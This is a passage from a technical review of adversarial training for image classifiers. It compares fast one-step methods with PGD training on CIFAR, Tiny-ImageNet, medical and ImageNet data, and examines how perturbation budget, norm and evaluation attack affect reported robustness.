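The table gives average accuracy in per cent and training time in minutes for the two versions of PGD training and three fast methods. LIET removes label information from the perturbations, N-FGSM adds extra noise, and NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and adversarial images across a whole batch.

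| Dataset | Training | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, averaged | 82.36 | 55.05 | 54.17 | 50.49 | 117 |
| | PGD, plain | 85.35 | 48.35 | 46.31 | 44.33 | 116 |
| | LIET | 80.68 | 56.69 | 55.97 | 49.99 | 43 |
| | N-FGSM | 78.59 | 53.64 | 53.07 | 47.77 | 32 |
| | NuAT | 80.98 | 55.33 | 54.63 | 50.10 | 49 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD, averaged | 57.62 | 32.31 | 31.90 | 26.90 | 117 |
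| | PGD, plain | 59.11 | 26.68 | 25.82 | 21.44 | 112 |
| | LIET | 50.47 | 32.64 | 32.44 | 26.64 | 39 |
| | N-FGSM | 53.22 | 30.58 | 30.35 | 24.86 | 34 |
| | NuAT | 52.63 | 25.37 | 21.63 | 14.41 | 52 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | PGD, averaged | 48.07 | 26.38 | 26.15 | 19.77 | 476 |
| | PGD, plain | 51.37 | 23.36 | 22.78 | 17.04 | 476 |
| | LIET | 44.80 | 26.64 | 26.52 | 19.88 | 191 |
| | N-FGSM | 47.50 | 25.52 | 25.22 | 18.79 | 136 |
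| | NuAT | 26.63 | 15.15 | 15.08 | 10.20 | 255 |

Keeping the best checkpoint works like early stopping, so a method that collapses late in training can still get a respectable score. Plain FGSM training, with no random start, scored 37.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack in this benchmark, but 0.00% in tests by Teymourian and colleagues.

### Weaker attacks mislead more on harder datasets

Accuracies under PGD-50 and AutoAttack differ more as the dataset gets harder. The next table shows how many percentage points accuracy falls from PGD-50 to AutoAttack, with the fall as a share of the PGD-50 score in brackets.

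| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged | 3.7 (7%) | 5.0 (16%) | 6.4 (24%) |
| PGD, plain | 2.0 (4%) | 4.4 (17%) | 5.7 (25%) |
| LIET | 6.0 (11%) | 5.8 (18%) | 6.6 (25%) |
| N-FGSM | 5.3 (10%) | 5.5 (18%) | 6.4 (25%) |
| NuAT | 4.5 (8%) | 7.2 (33%) | 4.9 (32%) |

A classifier trained with averaged PGD training misclassifies under AutoAttack about one in 15 of the CIFAR-10 images that it classifies correctly under PGD-50. On Tiny-ImageNet, it misclassifies about one in four such images.

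Giving PGD more steps does not fix this. For the same training method, going from 10 steps to 50 lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10, 0.4 on CIFAR-100 and 0.2 on Tiny-ImageNet. Judging by these changes alone, PGD appeared to have converged best on Tiny-ImageNet, although its result there was furthest from AutoAttack's.

The choice of attack also changes how the datasets compare. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives the share of a network's correct answers that stay correct under attack. For averaged PGD training, the shares under PGD-50 are 66% on CIFAR-10, 55% on CIFAR-100 and 54% on Tiny-ImageNet, so the two harder datasets look about equally hard to defend. Under AutoAttack, the shares are 61%, 47% and 41%, and Tiny-ImageNet is clearly worse. The real decline may be steeper, because AutoAttack targets only nine of the 199 wrong classes for each Tiny-ImageNet image.

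On CIFAR-10, PGD also overestimates the robustness of fast training more than that of full training. Every fast method in the benchmark was at least 4.4 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD-50, compared with 3.7 points for averaged PGD training. LIET was 1.8 points more accurate than averaged PGD training under PGD-50 but 0.5 points less accurate under AutoAttack. On Tiny-ImageNet, the accuracy of these two methods fell by almost the same amount, so the choice of attack barely affects the comparison.

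### Whether fast training matches full training

Pan and Yao conclude that one-step methods can match or exceed PGD training with a fraction of the compute. This is clearly true when the comparison is with plain PGD training. On CIFAR-10, 14 of the 19 fast methods beat its 44.33% accuracy under AutoAttack by at least one percentage point.

But plain PGD training is probably the wrong baseline, because it seems to be the only method in the benchmark trained without weight averaging. Pan and Yao write that they applied averaging to every method, yet they list PGD training both with and without it. On all three datasets, the plain version used 0.08 to 0.09 GB less memory than the averaged one, a difference about the size of two extra copies of the network's weights.

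Teymourian and colleagues compared N-FGSM with ten-step PGD training on a variant of ResNet-18, apparently without averaging in either case. Their results help separate the effect of averaging from the effect of the training attack. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Weight averaging | PGD training | N-FGSM | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (Teymourian and colleagues) | 46.15% | 43.95% | PGD by 2.2 |
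| Both (Pan and Yao) | 50.49% | 47.77% | PGD by 2.7 |
| N-FGSM only (Pan and Yao) | 44.33% | 47.77% | N-FGSM by 3.4 |

Full training scores two to three points higher than N-FGSM when both get the same treatment. N-FGSM scores higher only when it uses averaging and full training does not.

The best fast methods come within half a point of averaged PGD training on these three datasets. LIET trails it by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on CIFAR-100, and leads by 0.1 on Tiny-ImageNet. Both methods' scores on Tiny-ImageNet vary by about that much between seeds, so there is little evidence that fast training does better.

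One reason for caution is that Pan and Yao helped design four of the fast methods, including LIET, and also rewrote the others. Their four methods all rank near the top. The benchmark's code is public, so other researchers can check whether the rival methods would do better with different settings.

### What the time savings amount to

LIET took 33% to 40% as long to train as averaged PGD, and N-FGSM took 28% or 29% as long on every dataset. Pan and Yao write that the advantage of fast training narrows on Tiny-ImageNet. This is true for some methods but not for N-FGSM, which saved 85 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 340 minutes on Tiny-ImageNet.

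Some fast methods are slow on larger images. GradAlign, which penalises changes in the gradient's direction, took 599 minutes on Tiny-ImageNet, two hours longer than PGD training, and produced a less robust network. Others need a lot of memory. FGSM-PGI, which stores earlier perturbations as starting points, used 18.6 GB on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 4.6 GB each for LIET and averaged PGD training.

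The benchmark trains every method for the same number of epochs, not the same amount of time. A developer with 43 minutes could also run PGD training for fewer epochs, but the benchmark doesn't include that option. It could be a strong one, since Wong and colleagues reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with only ten epochs of PGD training, though under a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

### Rankings that do not carry over

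Pan and Yao also say that the methods rank in broadly the same order on each dataset. A rank correlation of 1 would mean an identical order, and 0 would mean no relation. For the 20 methods they tested on all three datasets, the rank correlation in AutoAttack accuracy is 0.84 between CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, 0.64 between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and only 0.43 between CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet.

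The top ranks are more stable than those figures suggest. Averaged PGD training, LIET, FGSM-PGI and three methods that start from a perturbation shared by many images stay in the top seven in every ranking. Most of the differences between rankings come from a few methods whose positions change a lot.

NuAT's rank changes most, from second on CIFAR-10 to last on both other datasets. The strength of its penalty may be the cause. Teymourian and colleagues report that the usual strength, 4, suits datasets with about ten classes, but that training collapses when there are many more. When they reduced it to 1 for those datasets, NuAT had the highest AutoAttack accuracy of the fast methods they tested on CIFAR-100 with two of their networks. It still did badly on Tiny-ImageNet, with 10.32%. Pan and Yao do not say which strength they used.

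Guided adversarial training (GAT), which also penalises changes in the network's outputs, declines more slowly. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 2.7 points higher than that of averaged PGD training and its robust accuracy 1.3 points lower, a trade-off many developers would accept. On Tiny-ImageNet, its clean accuracy was 9.3 points higher, but its robust accuracy was 8.4 points lower, at only 11.33%. A good CIFAR-10 score for either method therefore doesn't ensure robustness on a harder dataset.

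### A failed run that PGD mostly missed

ELLE, which penalises curvature in the loss, came last on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 32.46% across three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, which suggests that one run failed. Pan and Yao do not publish the separate scores, but we can roughly reconstruct them from the averages and standard deviations.

Suppose two runs had the same accuracy a and the third had a lower accuracy b. The average is then (2a + b)/3, and the standard deviation is (a − b)/√3. Solving these two equations for each attack gives the following estimates.

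| Attack | Reported average and deviation | Two good runs | Failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 50.74 ± 3.46 | 52.7% | 46.7% |
| PGD-50 | 47.19 ± 8.82 | 52.3% | 37.0% |
| CR attack | 39.77 ± 12.77 | 47.1% | 25.0% |
| AutoAttack | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 47.0% | 3.3% |

The last two columns are inferred rather than measured, but they are consistent with each other. The two good runs score nearly the same under the CR attack and AutoAttack, as do most healthy networks in the benchmark.

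If the estimates are right, the failed network had almost no real robustness, even though its accuracy under PGD-10 was only 6 points lower than that of the others. This looks more like gradient masking than an ordinary collapse, in which PGD-10 accuracy also drops to nearly zero. It would also explain how the network passed checkpoint selection, which relied on PGD-10.

NuAT showed a similar pattern on CIFAR-100. Its average accuracy was 25.37% under PGD-10, 21.63% under PGD-50, 17.66% under the CR attack and 14.41% under AutoAttack. For most methods, accuracy under the CR attack and AutoAttack differed by no more than about a tenth of a point, so NuAT's gap of about three points is a warning sign of masked gradients. Masked gradients do not affect AutoAttack's random search.

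On Tiny-ImageNet, NuAT failed because the network was a poor classifier. Its clean accuracy was only 26.63%, and more PGD steps made little difference.

### Medical images and other networks

Teymourian and colleagues tested fast methods on two medical datasets that earlier work had mostly ignored. PathMNIST has small colour images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, and TissueMNIST has small greyscale ones of kidney cells in eight. They used a budget of 8/255 for PathMNIST but 3/255 for TissueMNIST, because larger changes to its images might have altered the true class. The table gives the AutoAttack accuracy of a ResNet-18 variant in per cent. Their own method, SORA, shortens the attack's step when the loss begins to curve. PGD-2 and PGD-10 are full training with two and ten steps.

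| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | PathMNIST | TissueMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 43.95 | 21.75 | 15.77 | 1.90 | 48.15 |
| NuAT | 45.90 | 22.13 | 10.32 | 10.43 | 9.91 |
| ELLE | 40.63 | 19.70 | 14.29 | 34.60 | 42.67 |
| SORA | 43.83 | 21.56 | 15.38 | 35.54 | 47.06 |
| PGD-2 | 42.30 | 20.72 | 14.79 | 40.84 | 46.75 |
| PGD-10 | 46.15 | 22.88 | – | 50.70 | 48.56 |

Ten-step training beat the best fast method by less than a point on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TissueMNIST, but by 15 points on PathMNIST. The number of classes cannot explain this difference, because PathMNIST has fewer classes than CIFAR-10.

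On PathMNIST, PGD-2, which takes a second attack step, was more robust than every fast method on all five networks that Teymourian and colleagues tried. This was surprising because PGD-2 was slightly less robust than both N-FGSM and SORA on CIFAR-10. PGD-2 needs three gradient computations per batch, while N-FGSM and SORA need two.

N-FGSM can do better than its 1.90% on PathMNIST. Halving its step size raised its PathMNIST score under PGD-10 from 18.84% to 37.08%, but lowered its CIFAR-10 score from 48.73% to 39.84%. GradAlign scored at most 8.65% on PathMNIST across five settings. Teymourian and colleagues reasonably argue that a method is no longer fast if it needs a search for new settings on each dataset, since the developer could have spent that time on PGD training.

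However, they also used PathMNIST to choose two of SORA's three settings, which gave SORA an advantage there. The choice of settings mattered, since SORA's PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST ranged from 19.90% to 46.85% across the 27 combinations they tried. TissueMNIST is a fairer test because they tuned nothing on it, and N-FGSM beat SORA there by about a point.

SORA also has higher clean accuracy. On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes at full resolution, it scored 57.26% on clean images and 18.56% under AutoAttack, compared with 49.38% and 15.52% for N-FGSM. Each figure comes from a single run, and there is no PGD-trained network for comparison.

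Some fast methods also fail when the network changes. On CIFAR-10, moving from the ResNet-18 variant to a larger WideResNet had these effects on AutoAttack accuracy:

| Training | ResNet-18 variant | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a random start | 42.48% | 0.00% |
| NuAT | 45.90% | 7.13% |
| ELLE | 40.63% | 16.89% |
| N-FGSM | 43.95% | 45.26% |
| SORA | 43.83% | 44.96% |
| PGD-10 | 46.15% | 47.17% |

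Teymourian and colleagues attribute ELLE's trouble on the WideResNet to its penalty, which can grow large enough to cause numerical overflow. Testing only on ResNet-18 would miss failures like these. N-FGSM, SORA and PGD training gained about a point from the larger network, and the gap between fast and full training hardly changed.

Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, did not collapse on CIFAR-10 even with plain FGSM training. Nearly all the methods, including PGD-2, ended with between 21.5% and 22.2% accuracy under AutoAttack. But these networks were poor classifiers to begin with, because transformers usually need far more training images than CIFAR-10 has.

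Full training can also fail. Two of the networks trained on PathMNIST with TRADES, the form of full training that balances clean accuracy against robustness, scored exactly 18.64% on both clean and attacked images. They had apparently learned to assign every image to the most common class.

### The early networks rescored

When fast training first appeared, its published scores nearly matched those of full training. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on the original CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 and on two MNIST networks at 0.3. The table also gives results for two of AutoAttack's components, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss. All figures are in per cent.

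| Dataset | Training | Clean | Published | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, random start (Wong and colleagues) | 83.34 | 46.06 | 45.90 | 43.22 | 43.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | Free (Shafahi and colleagues) | 86.11 | 46.19 | 43.66 | 41.64 | 41.47 |
| MNIST | PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | 98.53 | 89.62 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 88.50 |
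| MNIST | FGSM, random start (Wong and colleagues) | 98.50 | 88.77 | 86.68 | 86.34 | 82.93 |

The three published CIFAR-10 scores are within one point of each other, but the AutoAttack scores span 2.6 points, with free training falling the most. The FGSM network beats the PGD network by about a point under cross-entropy but loses by about a point under the targeted DLR loss. The benchmark six years later shows the same reversal between LIET and averaged PGD training, so PGD with cross-entropy seems to have favoured fast training on CIFAR-10 from the start.

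This comparison does not control for architecture. Wong and colleagues used a ResNet-18 variant, while the other two groups used larger, wider networks, which tend to be more robust. Fast training came within a point of Mądry and colleagues' network despite using a smaller one, so its result is better than it looks.

Although MNIST is the easier dataset, the fast network scores 5.6 points lower than the PGD network on it. The fast network's published score was almost 6 points too high, compared with about one point for the PGD network. AutoAttack's random search was the strongest attack on both networks.

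This complicates the evidence that Wong and colleagues gave for the quality of fast training. They trained both small MNIST networks at a budget of 0.3 and tested them as follows.

| Test | PGD training | FGSM training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-50, ε = 0.1 | 97.66% | 97.53% |
| Proof, ε = 0.1 | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| PGD-50, ε = 0.3 | 89.90% | 88.77% |

The proof covers perturbations only up to 0.1, a third of the training budget, because the computation at 0.3 was too large to finish. At 0.1 the two networks are almost certainly equally robust. At 0.3 the only evidence is from PGD-50, which overestimated the fast MNIST network's robustness in Croce and Hein's test. Croce and Hein may have attacked a retrained copy, since its clean accuracy was 98.50% rather than the 99.20% that Wong and colleagues report, but the published robust accuracy they compare it with is the same 88.77%.

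On ImageNet, free training was the only method that Wong and colleagues compared with random-start FGSM training. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the FGSM network kept 30.18% accuracy under PGD-50 with ten restarts after 12 hours of training, and the free-trained network kept 31.08% after 52 hours. The fully trained ImageNet network that kept 27.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget had a published score of 33.38%.

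## Larger and unfamiliar perturbations

An attacker may use larger perturbations than the network was trained to resist, or perturbations of a different kind. Such an attack can be stronger even if it searches no better than PGD does.

### The curve of robust accuracy against budget

For each test image, let d be the size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify it, or 0 if the network already does. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images with d > ε.

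*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed studying accuracy as a function of the perturbation budget instead of at a single budget. The curve starts at the clean accuracy and can never rise, because a larger budget still allows every smaller change. It falls steeply at budgets where many images first become possible to misclassify and stays flat where few do.

Two networks' curves of accuracy against perturbation budget can cross. Suppose networks A and B both classify every unaltered image correctly. The smallest perturbation that causes an error on A is 1.5 units for every image. On B, it is 0.5 units for half the images and 3 units for the other half. At a budget of 1, A scores 100% and B scores 50%. At a budget of 2, A scores 0% and B still scores 50%. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) gives an example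 with the same scores. It also proves more generally that, for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other is more robust at every budget on the second.

They also found crossings on CIFAR-10, in small networks with two convolutional layers. The numbers in the table are robust accuracies under PGD. Margin training, one of the methods listed, pushes the decision boundaries away from the training images.

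| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images only | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| For proofs | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin and adversarial | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin, for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training gives the most robust network at 1/255 but the least robust of the four defended networks at 8/255. At 8/255, it trails the network trained for provable robustness by 19 points, though its one-point deficit to the last network in the table means little. A researcher who reported only one of these budgets could have recommended either method, depending on the budget. Of 22 papers on robustness from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one budget.

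A curve can also show that training has fitted the network to one budget. Risse and colleagues plotted the curves of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks trained at ε = 0.1, and both changed slope at about that budget. If training moves the decision boundary only just beyond 0.1, the network scores well at 0.1 and much worse at slightly larger budgets.

### One network tested at several budgets

Researchers plot robustness against the perturbation budget in two ways. The first is to test a single network at increasing budgets, which is useful for someone who already has a network and wants to know how it performs against a less restricted attacker. The second is to train and test a separate network at each budget, which shows how much robustness a training method can provide there. This second curve does not have to fall as the budget grows, because each point belongs to a different network.

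Adversarially trained networks keep some robustness to perturbations larger than their training budget. The network with margin and adversarial training in the table above was trained at 2/255 and kept 37% accuracy at twice that budget and 16% at four times. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that networks trained with small FGSM steps stayed robust at much larger budgets, though less so than networks trained with PGD at those budgets.

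A developer might therefore train at a larger budget than the expected attack, for a margin of safety. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) tried this on CIFAR-10 in *Make Some Noise*, which introduced N-FGSM. They kept the test budget at 8/255 and raised only the training budget. Each cell gives clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD-50 with ten restarts, in per cent.

| Training budget | FGSM, random start | GradAlign | N-FGSM |
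|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 84.05 / 46.08 | 81.90 / 48.14 | 80.58 / 48.12 |
| 12/255 | 65.22 / 0.00 | 73.29 / 50.60 | 71.46 / 50.23 |
| 16/255 | 76.66 / 0.00 | 61.30 / 46.67 | 63.18 / 46.46 |

For GradAlign and N-FGSM, training at 12/255 raised robust accuracy by about two points and lowered clean accuracy by about nine, which is a poor tradeoff for most uses. Training at 16/255 made both figures worse. But as attacks get stronger, the N-FGSM network trained at 16/255 loses accuracy much more slowly than the one trained at 8/255. Its accuracy is 17 points lower on clean images but less than two points lower at 8/255, so it very likely becomes the more accurate of the two at slightly larger perturbations.

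### A new network for each budget

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained ResNet-18 networks at budgets from 1/255 to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and from 1/255 to 12/255 on SVHN, the set of house numbers, in steps of 1/255. They trained without early stopping and tested each network at the budget used to train it. All their methods did about equally well up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN, but their results diverged at larger budgets. The table gives percentage accuracy under PGD-50 with ten restarts, averaged over five runs.

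| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 45.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Free, eight repeats | 45.90 | 0.00 | 43.16 | 18.50 |
| PGD-2 | 48.43 | 9.92 | 47.28 | 14.30 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58 | 28.88 | 42.08 | 24.04 |
| PGD-10 | 50.04 | 33.24 | 52.08 | 38.32 |

On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training works up to 6/255. Adding a random start extends this to 9/255, but robust accuracy is 0% at 10/255. De Jorge and colleagues write that the random-start version fails at 8/255, although their table lists 46.08% robust accuracy there. On SVHN, they report that it fails at 6/255. Early stopping preserves some robustness, with 22.24% accuracy at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10 training that is also stopped early.

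A second attack step delays the collapse but does not always prevent it. PGD-2 averaged 9.92% at 16/255 with a standard deviation of 14 points, so some runs failed and others did not. Adding GradAlign's penalty to PGD-2 raised the average to 29.80% and reduced the standard deviation to 0.42 points.

GradAlign did not collapse at perturbations up to 32/255 in these experiments, but Zhao and colleagues saw it collapse in all three of their runs at 16/255. The strength of GradAlign's penalty could explain the difference. Andriushchenko and Flammarion made the penalty ten times stronger at 16/255 than at 8/255, and found that training at 16/255 collapses if the penalty is too weak.

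N-FGSM needs less adjustment. De Jorge and colleagues used it to train a ResNet-18 variant, with noise set to twice the budget in every case except SVHN at 12/255, where they used three times. Training did not collapse on either dataset. The next table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Budget | FGSM | GradAlign | N-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 91.52 / 78.99 | 91.48 / 79.09 | 91.44 / 78.99 |
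| 4/255 | 88.59 / 65.99 | 88.55 / 65.65 | 88.36 / 66.06 |
| 6/255 | 85.17 / 54.00 | 85.23 / 53.99 | 84.56 / 53.94 |
| 8/255 | 86.62 / 0.00 | 81.69 / 44.11 | 80.36 / 44.36 |
| 10/255 | 83.35 / 0.00 | 77.73 / 35.72 | 75.81 / 36.73 |
| 12/255 | 78.51 / 0.00 | 73.46 / 28.66 | 71.03 / 30.45 |
| 14/255 | 77.31 / 0.00 | 67.87 / 22.93 | 66.49 / 25.08 |
| 16/255 | 75.88 / 0.00 | 61.66 / 18.40 | 62.86 / 19.00 |

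For perturbations up to 6/255, the method that needs the least compute performs as well as the others. Above that, N-FGSM outperforms GradAlign by up to two points. Larger networks need more careful tuning. On a WideResNet, N-FGSM needed noise four times the perturbation budget at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and smaller steps at 10/255 and 12/255 on SVHN. De Jorge and colleagues found no competitive setting for GradAlign on SVHN at 6/255 or above.

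PGD-10 training did not collapse at any of these budgets, and its lead over fast training grew with the budget. Against PGD-50 attacks, it beat GradAlign by 2.5 points at 8/255 and 4.4 at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and by 10 points at 8/255 and 14 at 12/255 on SVHN. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that the set of allowed changes grows so quickly with the budget that a single step explores too little of it.

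Testing with PGD alone probably overstates robustness at large perturbation budgets. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion switched from PGD-50 to AutoAttack, the robust accuracy of their GradAlign network fell by 3 points at 8/255 and by 8 points at 16/255, from 28.88% to 20.56%.

### ImageNet from 2/255 to 6/255

Wong and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 and attacked each at its own budget, using PGD-50 with ten restarts.

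| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Robust, 2/255 | Clean, 4/255 | Robust, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 60.90% | 43.43% | 55.45% | 30.18% |
| Free, four repeats | 64.37% | 43.28% | 60.42% | 31.08% |

Doubling the budget lowered robust accuracy by 13.3 points for FGSM training and 12.2 for free training. Clean accuracy fell by only about 5 and 4 points, so most of the loss comes from images that the networks still classify correctly without an attack. The choice of training method makes little difference at either budget.

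At 6/255, two groups report opposite results. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training reached 20.6% while the random-start version collapsed to 0.1%. De Jorge and colleagues found that plain FGSM training collapsed to 0.08% while the random-start version reached 16.49%, just behind N-FGSM at 17.12%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat their ImageNet runs with different random seeds because of the computation required. Either method can probably fail at around 6/255, and small differences in set-up or chance may decide which one does.

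### Why large budgets are hard to train for

Even methods that never collapse lose much of their accuracy at large perturbation budgets. N-FGSM's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 91% at 2/255 to 63% at 16/255 and 40% at 24/255. At 32/255, GradAlign reaches only 23.07% clean accuracy and 12.93% under PGD, while always predicting the same class would score 10%. A larger budget allows more changes to each image, so fewer of the features that separate the classes survive all of them.

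With a large perturbation budget, training can produce a network that assigns every image the same class. All five free-trained networks did this on SVHN at 12/255, and they scored exactly 18.50% because the most common class makes up that share of the test images. GradAlign's 24.04% is only 5.54 percentage points higher. Andriushchenko and Flammarion raised the budget gradually over the first five epochs on SVHN to make this failure less likely.

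A large enough perturbation budget makes the task impossible for any classifier. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two images of different classes, using about 10,000 images per dataset in most cases. The distance was 0.88 on MNIST, 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on a set of German traffic signs. They treat it as the budget at which accuracy and robustness must start to conflict, since the attacker can then turn one image into the other.

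The conflict begins at half that distance. If two images from different classes differ by 0.27, an attacker with a budget of 0.135 can turn both into the image halfway between them. The classifier can give that image only one label, so it must be wrong for one of the two originals. The limit is therefore about 0.44 for MNIST, 34/255 for CIFAR-10 and 9/255 for the traffic signs. These limits depend only on the closest pair, so a classifier attacked just above them may have to misclassify very few images. Larger samples may also contain closer pairs, which would lower the limits.

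By this measure, both the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 and the larger budget of 16/255 are well within what is possible, so the large losses at 16/255 do not come from overlapping pairs in this sample. But a perturbation can change what a person sees without turning the image into a copy of another photograph. Faint strokes may disappear, or a blurred animal may take on the outline of a different one. The original label is then no longer clearly right, and low robust accuracy is no longer clear evidence of a bad classifier.

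### Attacks under another norm

Robustness under ℓ∞ guarantees robustness under ℓ2 and ℓ1 only at very small budgets. A change's ℓ1 size (the sum of its entries' absolute values) is at least as large as its ℓ2 length, which is at least as large as its ℓ∞ size (the largest absolute value). A network that withstands every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 therefore also withstands every ℓ2 and ℓ1 change of up to 8/255, or about 0.031. The usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, about 16 times larger, so any robustness at that budget depends on how the network handles changes outside those it was trained on.

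Changing the norm used to measure perturbations can reverse which of two linear classifiers is more robust. Suppose classifiers A and B both give an image a score of 1, and their answers change when the score reaches 0. A has weights (1, 1, 1, 1), and B has weights (2, 0, 0, 0). The size of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer is the score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values under ℓ∞, by their Euclidean length under ℓ2, and by the largest absolute value under ℓ1.

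| Classifier | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

B is twice as robust as A under ℓ∞ because changing three of the four values doesn't help the attacker. Under ℓ1, A is twice as robust as B because no single value matters much to it.

On CIFAR-10, Risse and colleagues found that a network trained for ℓ∞ robustness did better under both norms than one trained for ℓ2 robustness with the same method. It also beat a network trained for several norms at once. The ℓ∞ network may have won under ℓ2 because it had trained on longer changes, rather than because robustness transfers well between norms. The ℓ2 network trained at a budget of 0.1, while an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.43. Rankings also shifted with the choice of budgets. When tested under ℓ∞ at 2/255, the ℓ2 network beat the one trained for several norms, but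 it lost to that network under ℓ2 at 0.1, its own training budget.

### An attack with a differently shaped budget

A threat model need not use one of the standard norms. Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, describe changes to an image as combinations of small wave patterns, each with its own position and frequency. There are more patterns than pixels, so the patterns overlap. Their budget is

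δᵀMδ ≤ r²

where the matrix M depends on the patterns and r sets the size. If M left every change as it was, this would be an ordinary ℓ2 budget. With their M, the allowed changes form an ellipsoid, longer in some directions than in others. The attack is a version of PGD with 20 steps, and it adapts both the step and the projection to this shape.

Kouni and colleagues made adversarial images on one network and tested them on others. The table gives the average share of images that fooled these other networks. The robust networks come from RobustBench. AutoAttack and a PGD attack based on Fourier frequencies had ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-100.

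| Attack | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, robust | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave patterns | 74.5% | 63.4% | 96.5% | 85.1% |
| AutoAttack | 33.6% | 30.9% | 90.1% | 44.4% |
| Fourier PGD | 32.8% | 32.1% | 74.2% | 46.0% |

The new method fooled the attacked network almost exactly as often as AutoAttack did. The new method's adversarial examples transferred better to other networks, but AutoAttack is not designed for transfer.

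The budgets are not comparable for a robustness score, even though Kouni and colleagues chose r so that the ellipsoid has the same volume as the box of changes open to the other attacks. An ellipsoid can match a box in volume and still allow much larger changes in some directions. For example, a square reaching from −1 to 1 in both directions has an area of 4, and so does an ellipse reaching from −10 to 10 in one direction and from −0.127 to 0.127 in the other. An attacker can use the long direction and ignore the short one. Even if the ellipsoid were a perfect ball, matching volumes for one 32×32 colour channel would let the attacker change a single value by more than 15 times the ℓ∞ limit.

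Doubling all the budgets raised AutoAttack's transfer rate on robust networks from 30.9% to 41.6% on ImageNet and from 44.4% to 64.9% on CIFAR-100. The wave-pattern attack's rate barely changed, going from 63.4% to 63.5% on ImageNet and from 85.1% to 83.8% on CIFAR-100. The budget may not constrain the wave-pattern attack at all, in which case matching the volumes would not make the comparison fair.

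Kouni and colleagues display a handful of adversarial images that score slightly better than AutoAttack's on a standard measure of similarity to the original, so the new attack's changes are not obviously cruder, at least in this small sample. A fairer test would measure the largest single change and the ℓ2 length of the new attack's perturbations across the whole test set, then give AutoAttack the same limits. Until someone does this, the results suggest that networks trained under ℓ∞ are vulnerable to other kinds of perturbation, but they do not lower any network's robust accuracy at 4/255 or 8/255.

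## Why harder datasets leave less robustness

Robust accuracy falls from one dataset to the next even when the budget and training method stay the same. Teymourian and colleagues used their fast method, SORA, to train a variant of ResNet-18 on four photographic datasets with a budget of 8/255. The last column shows accuracy under AutoAttack divided by clean accuracy, which is the share of correct answers that remain correct under attack.

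| Dataset | Classes | Training images per class | Colour values per image | Clean | AutoAttack | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 3,072 | 79.90% | 43.83% | 55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | 3,072 | 54.74% | 21.56% | 39% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 500 | 12,288 | 45.30% | 15.38% | 34% |
| ImageNet-100 | 100 | 1,170 | 150,528 | 57.26% | 18.56% | 32% |

Robust accuracy is lower on harder datasets partly because clean accuracy is lower, but the share of correctly classified images that remain correct under attack also falls. The number of classes, images per class, resolution and similarity between classes could all contribute, and most comparisons between datasets change several of these at once.

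### Too few training images

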